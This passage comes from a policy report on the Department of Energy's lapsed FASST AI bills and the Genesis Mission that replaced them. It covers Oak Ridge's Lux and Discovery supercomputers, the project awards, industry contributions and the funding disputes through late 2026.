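| Alignment research | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Risks listed for taxonomy | 7 | 9 | None |
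| New rules on foreign visitors | No | Yes | No |

The table gives the House bill as introduced. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology approved it a week later. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* records that the committee first amended the bill, then passed it by voice vote. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, welcomed the result, as did the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie pointed out in *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* that this was the last week of legislative work before the November election.

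### Why neither bill became law

Both bills stopped after committee approval. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no later action on its pages for the House bill (*Department of Energy AI Act of 2024*) and the Senate bill (*Department of Energy AI Act*). The leaders of the two chambers never scheduled floor votes on the bills and did not publicly explain why, so any account of why they failed is partly guesswork.

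Lack of time is the most likely explanation. The Senate committee had planned to take up S. 4664 on 26 September but did not approve it until two weeks after the election. That left about six weeks, including the holidays, for the bill to pass both chambers and reach the president. It was also competing with many other bills. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources approved 75 measures that day, more than ever before, according to its *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024). Streater reported in *Senators look to pass offshore energy, wildfire bills* (2024) that the committee's leaders were looking for a way to get dozens of them into law before the end of the year.

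The AI bill was not an obvious priority. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Business Meeting to Consider Pending Legislation* (2024) shows that members approved it by voice vote in a single block with bills on ski areas, national monuments and grazing permits. This suggests that nobody on the committee objected strongly, but it doesn't show how many senators would have fought for the bill. The bill was also losing its main champion, Manchin, who chaired his last committee meeting that November and did not return in the next Congress.

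Even with more time, the two chambers would have had to reconcile very different bills. The House bill would have provided a fixed, modest sum and no program called FASST, while the Senate committee's bill would have created FASST and eight centers but specified no sum. The election may have made a compromise less attractive, because Republicans were about to control both chambers and the White House and could expect to write a bill more to their liking in a few months. Both versions of S. 4664 also cited Biden's executive order, which Trump had promised to repeal, but no senator is on record as opposing the bill for that reason, and it had a Republican co-sponsor.

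Even if Congress had authorized FASST, the authorization would not have paid for it. DOE had asked for more AI money for fiscal year 2025, but Congress never passed regular appropriations bills for that year. It relied on temporary extensions and then, in March 2025, on a law that kept most spending near the previous year's level until the end of September. This made a new program worth billions of dollars hard to fund. DOE could still use its general research budget for AI projects like those planned under FASST, but it is unclear how much of that money, if any, it spent under the FASST name.

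## What replaced FASST, and what is Oak Ridge's part in it?

FASST did not outlast the Biden administration. Its bills lapsed in January 2025, and on 20 January President Trump revoked the executive order that had led DOE to open its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. Lockwood has since marked his notes on FASST as historic and written that the Genesis Mission replaced it.

Congress gave DOE new money for AI before Genesis existed. Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the budget reconciliation law of July 2025 included $150 million for DOE to work toward self-improving AI models for science and engineering, mainly by cleaning and preparing data. NNSA received another $115 million to speed up its missions with AI.

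Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), put the Secretary of Energy in charge of the work within DOE and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in charge of coordinating the other agencies. DOE was to build an "American Science and Security Platform" combining supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data, foundation models and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own). DOE had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

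Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs the program. DOE wants American scientists and engineers to be twice as productive within ten years, and their work to have twice the impact (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). When a House committee asked how DOE would judge success, Gil named computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists adopt them. DOE could do well on all four measures without showing that scientific productivity had doubled.

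### How Genesis compares with FASST

| | FASST, as proposed in 2024 | Genesis Mission, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | DOE's classified and unclassified holdings, made AI-ready | DOE's data, plus data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| Computing | New DOE supercomputers that use less energy for AI | DOE's existing machines, commercial cloud computing, and new machines, one of them co-funded by a company |
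| Models | DOE's own models, some of them very large | Scientific models that DOE funds, plus general models from AI companies |
| Applications | Energy, medicine, the grid, the nuclear stockpile, automated laboratories | A similar but longer list, drawn up by more than 15 agencies |
| Legal basis | Two bills that lapsed | An executive order |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year in the first Senate bill, later removed | No sum in the order; DOE pays for awards from several sources |
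| Safety | Alignment research and a list of AI risks in the Senate bill | Security rules and vetting of users in the order |

Most of the similarities do not show that Genesis grew out of FASST. The order does not mention FASST, and any plan to use AI at DOE's laboratories would start from the same data, machines and staff. Genesis also matches advice from some of FASST's critics. The Software & Information Industry Association had told DOE that it would need commercial cloud computing, and the order includes it, but there is no sign that the association's advice was the reason.

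The first awards are the best evidence that FASST's successor inherited parts of it. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories, and Zhang found that DOE had first opened some of them to applicants in 2024, when FASST was still its plan. The awards included $30 million to Argonne for a consortium that will build self-improving models for several sciences, and $40 million to four laboratories for the American Science Cloud, which DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* calls the cornerstone of the platform's infrastructure. These two projects cover much of what DOE had wanted from FASST's model and data pillars, although it is not clear whether they were among those first opened to applicants in 2024.

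Georgia Tourassi, who told Congress in 2024 that the laboratories should run AI research centers together, now leads development of the American Science Cloud, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission*. The cloud connects data, models and computers across all 17 laboratories, so Oak Ridge has a more definite role in Genesis than it had in FASST.

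The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists infrastructure, data, models and partnerships as the program's pillars. FASST's fourth pillar was applications rather than partnerships. Genesis also includes many applications, but DOE now treats outside partners as part of the program's foundation.

### What happened to the safety work

The Senate bill's provisions on alignment, deception and unwanted autonomous action never became law, so Genesis had no statutory safety program to build on. The order's security provisions cover classification, export controls, cybersecurity, and checks on the people who want to use the platform. It does not mention alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, or the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. DOE must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, results and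 partnerships, but the order does not require a report on risks from the models.

These omissions do not show that DOE stopped its safety work. NNSA began testing models before Biden's order required it, and it can continue without the Genesis order. But the program has made some of the risks in the Senate bill more of a practical concern. The order calls for AI agents that automate research and laboratories where AI directs experiments, and Argonne's consortium aims to build models that improve themselves. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, noted that biotechnology research routinely raises dual-use concerns, meaning that the same result can help or harm. It saw the order as a chance to modernize oversight.

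### Lux and Discovery

DOE announced two new supercomputers for Oak Ridge on 27 October 2025, four weeks before the Genesis order. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) puts the total public and private investment at more than $1 billion but does not give a figure for each machine. As with Frontier, AMD supplies the processors for both machines and HPE builds them.

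DOE bought Lux, the smaller machine, under an unusual arrangement in which AMD also invested and gets a share of the computing time in return. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility sets aside half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year for Genesis. The other half is for paying customers, public or private, and AMD will use some of it for development and testing. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously.

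DOE planned to have Lux running in early 2026, but Oak Ridge was still installing it in July. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* on 20 November that the machine was live. Even with the delay, that was only 13 months after the announcement. Lockwood had complained in 2024 that DOE built its machines too slowly. Lux suggests that a shared investment can be much faster, but sharing leaves DOE's own program with half of the machine.

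Lux has more than 4,000 GPUs in over 500 nodes. Each GPU has 288 GB of fast memory, more than four times as much as one of Frontier's, so a trillion-parameter model fits on far fewer of them:

14,000 GB ÷ 288 GB per GPU ≈ 49 GPUs, compared with 219 on Frontier

Each GPU can also perform up to 5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that Lux offers for AI training. If training reached 32% of that peak, as the Oak Ridge team's did on Frontier, the speed of 4,000 GPUs would be:

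4,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.32 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second

At that speed, the earlier training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take about seven months, compared with ten on all of Frontier. This comparison favors Lux, because 8-bit arithmetic is less precise than the arithmetic the team used on Frontier, and nobody has shown that Lux can reach the same efficiency with it. Even at that speed, the run would take about 2.6 million node-hours, or a year and a half of Genesis's share. Lux makes it much easier to train models of moderate size, but DOE could not use it to keep up with the AI companies' largest models.

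Lux entered the TOP500 ranking in November 2026 in 14th place, with 221 petaflops. That is about a sixth of Frontier's score, on a test that favors machines built for simulation. The two machines therefore suit different work, and Oak Ridge has connected them. A research team with time on both can run simulations on Frontier, save the results to shared storage, and train a model on them with Lux. FASST's planners had wanted to train models on simulation results in much the same way.

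Frontier remains a general scientific machine. AMD, which made its chips, reports that researchers have used it to cut one analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute, and that others are using it to study materials that could produce tritium fuel for fusion reactors. The speedup in the image analysis may owe as much to better software as to the machine.

Discovery, which DOE chose through an ordinary competitive procurement, will succeed Frontier as Oak Ridge's main supercomputer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) expects delivery in 2028 and "significantly greater performance than Frontier", and Tom's Hardware reports that it will start work in 2029. Discovery will use AMD's MI430X chips, which AMD designed with high-precision arithmetic in mind, so DOE evidently still wants its largest machine to be good at simulation as well as AI.

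### The projects

DOE chose its first large group of Genesis projects on 22 July 2026. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. More companies than universities take part, but the companies are mostly junior partners. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, aims to make nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run. DOE still had to negotiate the awards and could withdraw any of them.

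Most of the other projects are small. DOE had offered $293 million, an average of about $1 million per project, or less excluding the nuclear project. A million dollars would not pay for the team of around 100 people that Stevens had wanted for each FASST model, so the July awards are better understood as trials of many ideas.

Larger awards followed in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 "Phase II" projects worth a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six more small ones. By then, DOE had begun to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in many places where it used to write AI. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its fusion device, and a team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that others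 can train models on it. DOE counted 297 projects in the program's first year.

Lockwood argued early on that the order implicitly played down basic science, because its priority fields were practical ones such as manufacturing, critical materials and semiconductors. DOE has not followed that list strictly. One of the October awards went to MIT for calculations in fundamental particle physics, and the December 2025 awards included high-energy and nuclear physics.

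Oak Ridge leads nine of the July projects and takes part in 32 others, according to the laboratory's *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*. Two of the nine resemble FASST's idea of a scientific foundation model. Dan Lu's team is developing one to forecast surface water and groundwater across the continental United States, and Stephen DeWitt's team is building Pipit, a "foundation model factory" that will produce custom models for manufacturers. Others cover fusion plant design, rare earth elements, and computing that imitates the brain to save energy.

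### Does the government still need its own models?

DOE's economic case for FASST was that companies would not do this work unprompted. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reports that 11 companies promised Genesis $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the two chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD. The credits probably cost the companies less to provide than their stated value.

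This help weakens the argument for a government-built general model. Research teams in Genesis can use advanced models from the program's industry partners, so a chemist who needs help with code or the published literature does not have to wait for DOE to train a model. Lockwood recommended roughly this arrangement in 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, adds that partnerships could teach the government how to apply AI well, while DOE contributes its datasets, instruments and scientific staff.

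Companies have not taken over the rest of FASST's purpose, though. Public money, not company credits, pays for the teams that clean DOE's data and run its experiments. Gil told the House committee that DOE would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field" to prepare useful datasets, and that this would extend AI from language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering. A year into the program, he said a huge amount of this work remained. Fu's claim that the private sector would not do it alone still looks right. The companies joined after the government had set up the program, and some of them sell the hardware it uses.

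Researchers also have scientific reasons to want public models. McKenzie describes an article for *Science* in which Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler wrote that researchers must be able to check the data, methods, code and outputs behind an AI result, and called for more open-source models. Commercial models often don't allow such checks, and their owners can change or withdraw them in the middle of a study. DOE seems to agree, since *The Genesis Mission* (DOE, 2025) lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative that began in August 2026. DOE's original argument also still applies to classified weapons work.

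FASST's premise was therefore too broad. The government has good reason to build specialized models and prepare the data for them, but much less reason to build its own general model.

### Where the money comes from

The Genesis order committed no money. The largest figure attached to the program is the more than $5 billion in federal commitments that Kratsios announced in July 2026 (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). That total combines contributions from more than 15 agencies, so it can't be compared directly with the $2.4 billion a year that the first Senate bill would have authorized for DOE alone. It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, on the day of the announcement, a senior White House science official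 told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

Critics suspect that Genesis is growing at the expense of other research. Lockwood read the order as a redirection of existing investment, since it tells DOE to identify computers it can already use rather than buy new ones. At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, welcomed Genesis but said the administration's cuts would harm it, citing a proposed 7% reduction for DOE's Office of Science, billions of dollars in terminated grants, and the firing of scientists. By November 2026 there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to the program. Gil disputed them in an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

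The published sums support part of the criticism. The December 2025 awards and the $293 million that DOE offered in 2026 add up to $613 million, while the reconciliation law provided at most $265 million. DOE must take the rest from its regular budget, now or in later years. These totals don't show whether the same offices would otherwise have spent the money on other research, because DOE has long spent part of its regular budget on AI and had planned some of these awards before Genesis began.

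Gil says Genesis needs more funding. He called it a "decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027. A Senate draft from November would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices.

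That is slightly more than the $455 million DOE requested for all its AI projects in 2024, and about a fifth of the annual figure in the first Senate bill. A former congressional staffer told Axios that the laboratories' briefings in 2023 had included talk of far more: tens of billions of dollars over five years. Congress has not passed a final budget for 2027, so DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December.
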